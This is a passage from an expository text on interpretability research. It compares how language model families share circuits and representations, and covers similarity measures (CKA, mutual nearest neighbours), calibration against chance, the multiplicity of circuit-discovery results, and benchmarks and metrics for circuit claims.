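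Mamba also has an induction circuit, although it lacks the attention heads that define one in a transformer. In the "Ada Byron" example, Mamba combines the two names one token later than a transformer. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, writes the pair into the running state, and the model retrieves "Byron" from that state when "Ada" occurs again. Most of this happens in layer 17 of 24. In Trott's terms, the two circuits are functionally the same but configurationally different. A prediction that a new architecture will store pairs of neighbouring tokens and look them up would have been correct for Mamba, but a prediction about attention heads would not have applied.

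The strong agreement may come from the shared training text. If so, two transformers trained on different text could have less in common than Pythia and Mamba. The study changed the architecture but not the data, so testing this explanation would require training the same architecture on different text.

### Do embeddings have to bunch in a narrow cone?

Evidence from a single family is sometimes enough to settle a general claim. In many transformers, the vectors for unrelated tokens point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. This matters for comparisons between models because even unrelated vectors then have a high cosine similarity.

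Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argued in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) that the cone comes from the architecture. An older explanation was that the training objective causes it by treating rare tokens differently from common ones. But Godey and colleagues found the same bunching in language models that should not be affected by this difference, and in transformers for other kinds of data, such as images and speech.

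Machina and Mercer replied in the same year with *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which reported that the larger Pythia models spread their embeddings fairly evenly in all directions. These models are ordinary transformers with self-attention, so if the measurement is right, the architecture doesn't make a cone inevitable. It could still make one likely, and the many families that have a cone are evidence that it does. It is reasonable to expect anisotropy in an unexamined model, but better to measure it, which takes little work.

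### Why families are not independent samples

Agreement among many models is weaker evidence if the models resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the claim. The 14 families in the steering retest come from eight developers. The paper's appendix lists the architectures of 37 models, including 13 Llamas and nine Qwens. Ten of the 37 are instruction-tuned versions of other models on the list. All 37 use rotary position encoding, and 31 use the same activation function in the MLP.

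Training data overlap as well, since most developers start from large crawls of the same public web. Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile. Some models also learn from others through distillation, in which a student model trains to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues name Gemma 2 9B as an example of such a student. A student may inherit quirks from its teacher, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between models with no such link.

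Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. Suppose one wants to estimate an average over $n$ models that come in equal families of $m$, and results within a family correlate at $\rho$. The sample is then as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 36 models in 14 families, $m$ is about 2.6. With a correlation of 0.8, the result is $36/(1+1.57\times0.8)\approx16$. By the same formula, Lee's 16 models from seven families, in the study of key lengths, count as about eight.

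Even 16 is too many if the families resemble each other. If results from different families correlate at $\tau$, the denominator gains another term:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho+(n-m)\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.2$, the 36 models count as only about four. Adding more families of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\tau$, which is five here. These correlations are illustrative. The real values depend on the property and must be measured on several models in each of several families. Real families are also unequal in size, which lowers the effective number further if every model has the same weight.

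Shared ancestry among models weakens the evidence from their agreement much more than the evidence from their disagreement. If all 36 models had responded to function vectors, the cause might have been something nearly all of them share, and a model with a different design could have behaved differently. Da Silva and colleagues instead found large differences, which are harder to dismiss because the models have so much in common. A counterexample such as Pythia's evenly spread embeddings is also just as strong however closely the other models are related. Adding one family with a different design and different data is therefore a better way to support a general claim than adding several more versions of Llama.

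## How measures and analysts' choices can produce agreement

Models from different families can agree because they share data or ancestry. They can also appear to agree because a similarity measure gives unrelated models a high score, or because researchers chose analysis settings that lead to the same answer for both models. The choice of measure or settings can also make similar models look different. Before comparing two models, researchers therefore need to know the measure's null baseline, which is the score it gives unrelated models, and how much a result changes within one model when only the analysis changes.

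### Two measures of similarity

Two models turn the same inputs into vectors with different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so the vectors cannot be compared directly. Similarity measures instead compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every vector and then computes the dot product of every pair. With $n$ inputs this gives an $n\times n$ table $K$. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

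$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

The measure is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and rotating or rescaling either model's vectors doesn't change it.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $N^A(i)$ and $N^B(i)$, and computes the share that the lists have in common:

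$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N^A(i)\cap N^B(i)|}{k}.$$

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose model A places six words on a line, with "cat" and "dog" at 0 and 1, "car" and "truck" at 10 and 11, and "red" and "blue" at 20 and 21. Model B has the same pairs, but the colours are at 10 and 11 and the vehicles at 20 and 21. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the larger distances have changed.

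### The Platonic hypothesis and similarity by chance

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even when the models learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is true, strong universality becomes more accurate as models improve, and a researcher could expect a capable new model to resemble those already studied.

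Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. With CKA, another similarity measure, they found only "a very weak trend", as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026).

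Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width. If we shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, any remaining similarity is due to chance, but CKA does not fall to zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact expected value after shuffling:

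$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1},\qquad P=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is how much a model's vectors vary along one of their main directions, and $P$ is roughly the number of directions the model uses. For 1,024 random vectors, the chance score is about 0.20 with 256 dimensions and 0.80 with 4,096. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but these scores still rise if a larger model uses more directions. The chance score for mKNN is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is about 1% for ten neighbours.

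The other reason is depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, an observed score $s$ becomes

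$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

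This weakens the case for global convergence but does not refute it, because a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. The neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on remained after the correction.

Some of the similarity that comes with width may also be real. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that a wider model can store features in directions that are closer to orthogonal, so the features interfere less and the structure shared with other models becomes clearer. Among 30 models, the feature directions that sparse autoencoders found were closer to orthogonal in the wider models. Shuffling can't measure this effect, because it estimates only the similarity that remains when inputs no longer correspond.

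### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that replacing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate scale from distance, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common is meant to be a global measure that ignores exact distances.

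On the same 204 pairs, this share was above chance every time and generally grew with model size, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its normalized distances $D_A$ and $D_B$ agree:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{t}\right).$$

A 10% difference in distance gives a weight of 0.91 for $t=1$ and 0.39 for $t=0.1$. Neighbour overlap kept 86% of its value at $t=1$, 39% at $t=0.1$ and 6% at $t=0.01$, and tree overlap fell almost identically. Stricter weights must lower the scores, so the fall is weak evidence. The scores' growth with model size also flattened, which is better evidence. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, and much less on distances.

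Shi and colleagues dispute the evidence from trees. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on nearest neighbours share much of their trees. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but the match did not clearly improve with model size. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement, which would explain why it correlated with mKNN at 0.97 in You and colleagues' data.

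### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers. The threshold $\tau$ depends on the pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.36, but another of its layers uses many directions, which raises the threshold to 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.20, so the larger model appears less similar. If the best pair's own chance score were 0.05, using that as the threshold would give 0.33.

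They measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models in four families.

| Family | Highest CKA over layers | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA 1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or weakened where the chance score grew at least as fast as CKA, and remained in Pythia, where CKA grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. Gröger and colleagues may therefore have lost the trend because they calibrated a maximum over layers.

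This neither establishes nor rules out global convergence. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA 1 contribute only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibration would weaken the trend in Pythia, but the trend did not weaken as much as they had specified. The calibrated maximum remains a valid test of whether two models agree more than by chance, but it is a poor measure of how much they agree when the chance score differs between models.

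Even the trend in mKNN with model size depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length. With this preparation, mKNN rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ (rank correlation 0.84). When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, mKNN fell with size (−0.92), and the trend in CKA also reversed. A few very large activations could therefore determine whether larger models seem to converge.

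The amount of agreement is modest too. With 256 images and ten neighbours, the typical vision and language models shared 9% of neighbours, compared with 4% by chance. With 16,384 images they shared 0.85%, compared with 0.06% by chance. The shared percentage fell by a factor of ten, while its ratio to chance rose from about 2 to 14. Koepke and colleagues had seen a similar fall and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the ten nearest images being much closer together in a larger collection. For Pythia models that differ only in their seed, the shared percentage hardly changed with the number of images.

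All sides report that vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance. Two language models from different families may well agree more, since both learn from text, but these experiments did not test that. Shared neighbours also would not show that two models compute their representations in the same way.

### One behaviour, 7,561 analyses

Circuits are closer to what most predictions about mechanisms concern, but finding them involves more choices than computing a similarity score. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much those choices matter for GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, after fixing the plan and criteria before the main run.

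Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software:

- the method for scoring connections
- what replaces a removed activation
- the altered prompts that supply replacements
- the measure of success
- the threshold that determines circuit size
- the wording of the prompts
- the sample of prompts, set by a random seed

One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 52% of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced one.

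A fixed program turned every circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The claim stated whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. A flip occurs when two analyses lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, the flip rate is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

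The result was 0.73, compared with the 0.89 that nine equally common claims would give. The most common claim, made in 41% of analyses, was a distributed circuit in early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in late layers at 28%.

| What all analysts hold fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 |
| Measure of success | 0.59 |
| What replaces a removed activation | 0.70 |
| Method for scoring connections | 0.70 |
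| Sample of prompts | 0.73 |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 0.27 |

Agreeing on the measure of success helped more than agreeing on any of the other six choices, but it removed only 0.14. Circuit size, which results from the seven choices, matters much more. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and much of the 0.73 comes from comparing tiny circuits with huge ones, which few researchers would expect to match.

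The figure of 0.27 is too favourable, however, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which touch so many components that they all led to the same claim. Without them, the flip rate between circuits of equal size is about 0.45, calculated from Mahale's results for each size. Analysts who agreed on a small circuit size would still often disagree about where the behaviour is located.

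Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also led to a single claim every time. Two teams that chose large circuits could therefore appear to replicate a finding across two models without having learned anything about either. Similarly, a small overlap between circuits from different families would not show that their mechanisms differ, because the typical pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of their connections even though both came from the same model and task. A better comparison would run the same range of analyses on both models and check whether results differ more between the models than within each.

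The evidence comes from one model, one task and an uneven set of analyses. One measure of success accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits because the others more often failed to produce any. Mahale plans to repeat the work on Pythia-160M.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Several circuits may meet the usual criteria for the same behaviour, so researchers cannot use those criteria to identify a single correct one. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 for toy models small enough to check every candidate. Many different circuits met the criteria, as did different interpretations of what a circuit computes.

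Different circuits need not reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands or a mixture of them. For each model and set of tokens, they ran ACDC three times. This algorithm tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

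Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for different token-frequency bands perform one computation, and that the circuit-finding algorithm keeps different members of a set of interchangeable connections. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained connections that the others lacked, but those connections also helped with common tokens. A core shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between bands also worked.

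They also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not only those the algorithm selected. This raised accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A circuit can therefore appear to work in a second model because the test restores connections that the circuit leaves out.

Mahale reached a different conclusion about function. Two circuits either both solved or both failed a given prompt 60% of the time, but Cohen's κ was only 0.015, so they agreed hardly more than circuits with the same accuracy would by chance. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the algorithm, while Mahale changed the method and included circuits that solved only about half the prompts, which can't be equivalent to circuits that work. Together, the results suggest that circuits from one well-chosen method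 may be interchangeable even when their connections differ, but that circuits from different methods may not be.

### Circuits that every task shares

A circuit can also recur because the model needs its components for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples.

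When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent across examples. In the typical case, 89% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs.

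Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another task's circuit, but only 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

The method again affected the result. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods on two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who use one method on several families could therefore find similar circuits everywhere and still learn little about the task. To support a claim about the task, they should also remove the circuit and test unrelated tasks in each family.

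### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

So far, researchers have had to describe a mechanism in each model before comparing the descriptions. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that skips this step. They call two models interpretively equivalent if they share an interpretation, meaning a short algorithm that explains how each performs the task. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

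This moves the comparison from one circuit to the set of networks that could carry out the same algorithm, which is attractive when many circuits implement one computation, as in the copying task. Sun and Toneva give an algorithm that estimates equivalence, apply it to transformers, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence from the similarity of the models' representations.

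Those conditions make the choice of similarity measure important here too. For example, a test that compared only embeddings could wrongly classify the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition as equivalent. Even a correct finding of equivalence would not identify the shared algorithm, though it would give researchers a reason to try an explanation found in one model on the other.

### Random models, directions and components

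Testing an untrained model shows what the architecture and input text produce alone. This control has changed the interpretation of several results, such as the uniform lengths of key vectors, which also occur in models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders need the same check, because Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from trained transformers and from transformers with random weights received similar automated interpretability ratings. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words even if the transformer was never trained. If such features match across two model families, the match may reflect the text rather than what the models learned.

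Random directions serve as the same kind of control for probes and steering vectors. A large vector can disturb a model whatever its direction, so a steering vector should outperform random vectors of the same length. The control is less useful for showing that two concepts are orthogonal, because random directions are already nearly orthogonal.

Researchers compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing other components. The two sets must match in type as well as number. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 shared components are MLPs, but MLPs make up only about 4% of all components, so a random set of 17 would usually contain one or none. Removing the shared set would probably do more harm simply because it contains more MLPs. Li and Subramani therefore matched both number and type.

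A control can mislead if it ignores an important difference, such as circuit size. In Mahale's study, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random circuits of the same size, 0.27 compared with 0.42. Across all sizes, the discovered circuits had the higher rate, 0.73 compared with 0.68, which makes circuit discovery look worse than chance. This happened because large random circuits, which can lead to only one claim, lowered the random average.

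### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark can remove some of this freedom by fixing the tasks, prompts and measures for everyone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide one with four tasks and tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a hidden test set. The score for a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

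where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to an alternative, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes, so that no single threshold decides the ranking. They report both the area under the resulting curve and the curve's distance from 1. These two measures can favour different methods. A circuit without the heads that suppress the right answer might reach $f=1.3$, which improves the area but counts as an error of 0.3 in the distance.

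On the benchmark, methods that estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep found the best circuits. In a separate track on locating concepts, sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. These comparisons of methods do not test whether model families share mechanisms. The John-and-Mary task is the only one on which all four models can be compared meaningfully, because GPT-2 small fails at almost all the others. Its accuracy on simple multiple-choice questions, for example, is 6%.

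### Necessity, sufficiency and stability

Barez and colleagues propose a broader set of tests for interpretability claims. Let $M$ be a model's performance on a behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its performance when researchers replace the activations of a set of components $S$, and $M_S$ its performance when they replace everything else. With averages over prompts,

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_S}{M}.$$

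Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If removing $S$ reduces its accuracy to 25%, the rate for guessing, necessity is only $1-25/80=0.69$. A circuit that only guesses would still get a sufficiency of $25/80=0.31$. Subtracting the score of a fully ablated model, as Mueller and colleagues do, would correct both scores.

Li and Subramani use a stricter formula for necessity. They take the model's accuracy after removing a matched random set, subtract its accuracy after removing the circuit, and divide by its normal accuracy. If removing the random set leaves 30% accuracy, the same circuit scores $(30-25)/80=0.06$. Barez and colleagues also recommend random sets of equal size, but as a separate comparison. Two papers could therefore correctly report necessities of 0.69 and 0.06 for the same circuit.

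Backup circuits can also lower the measured necessity of an important component. A large circuit can easily score high on sufficiency, and the whole model always scores 1. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

One measure of specificity divides the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a circuit harms all behaviours equally, the score is 0.5 with one control and 0.17 with five. Scores from two families are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same controls.

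To test stability, they recommend repeating a method with several seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts, then averaging the similarity between the results. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis and that running all the tests takes a lot of resources. The score also depends on how similarity is measured. The 75 copying circuits would score lower if researchers compared their connections than if they tested each circuit on the others' inputs. Testing on inputs is also easier to extend to another model family, because researchers can give both models the same task even though their connections have no natural counterparts.
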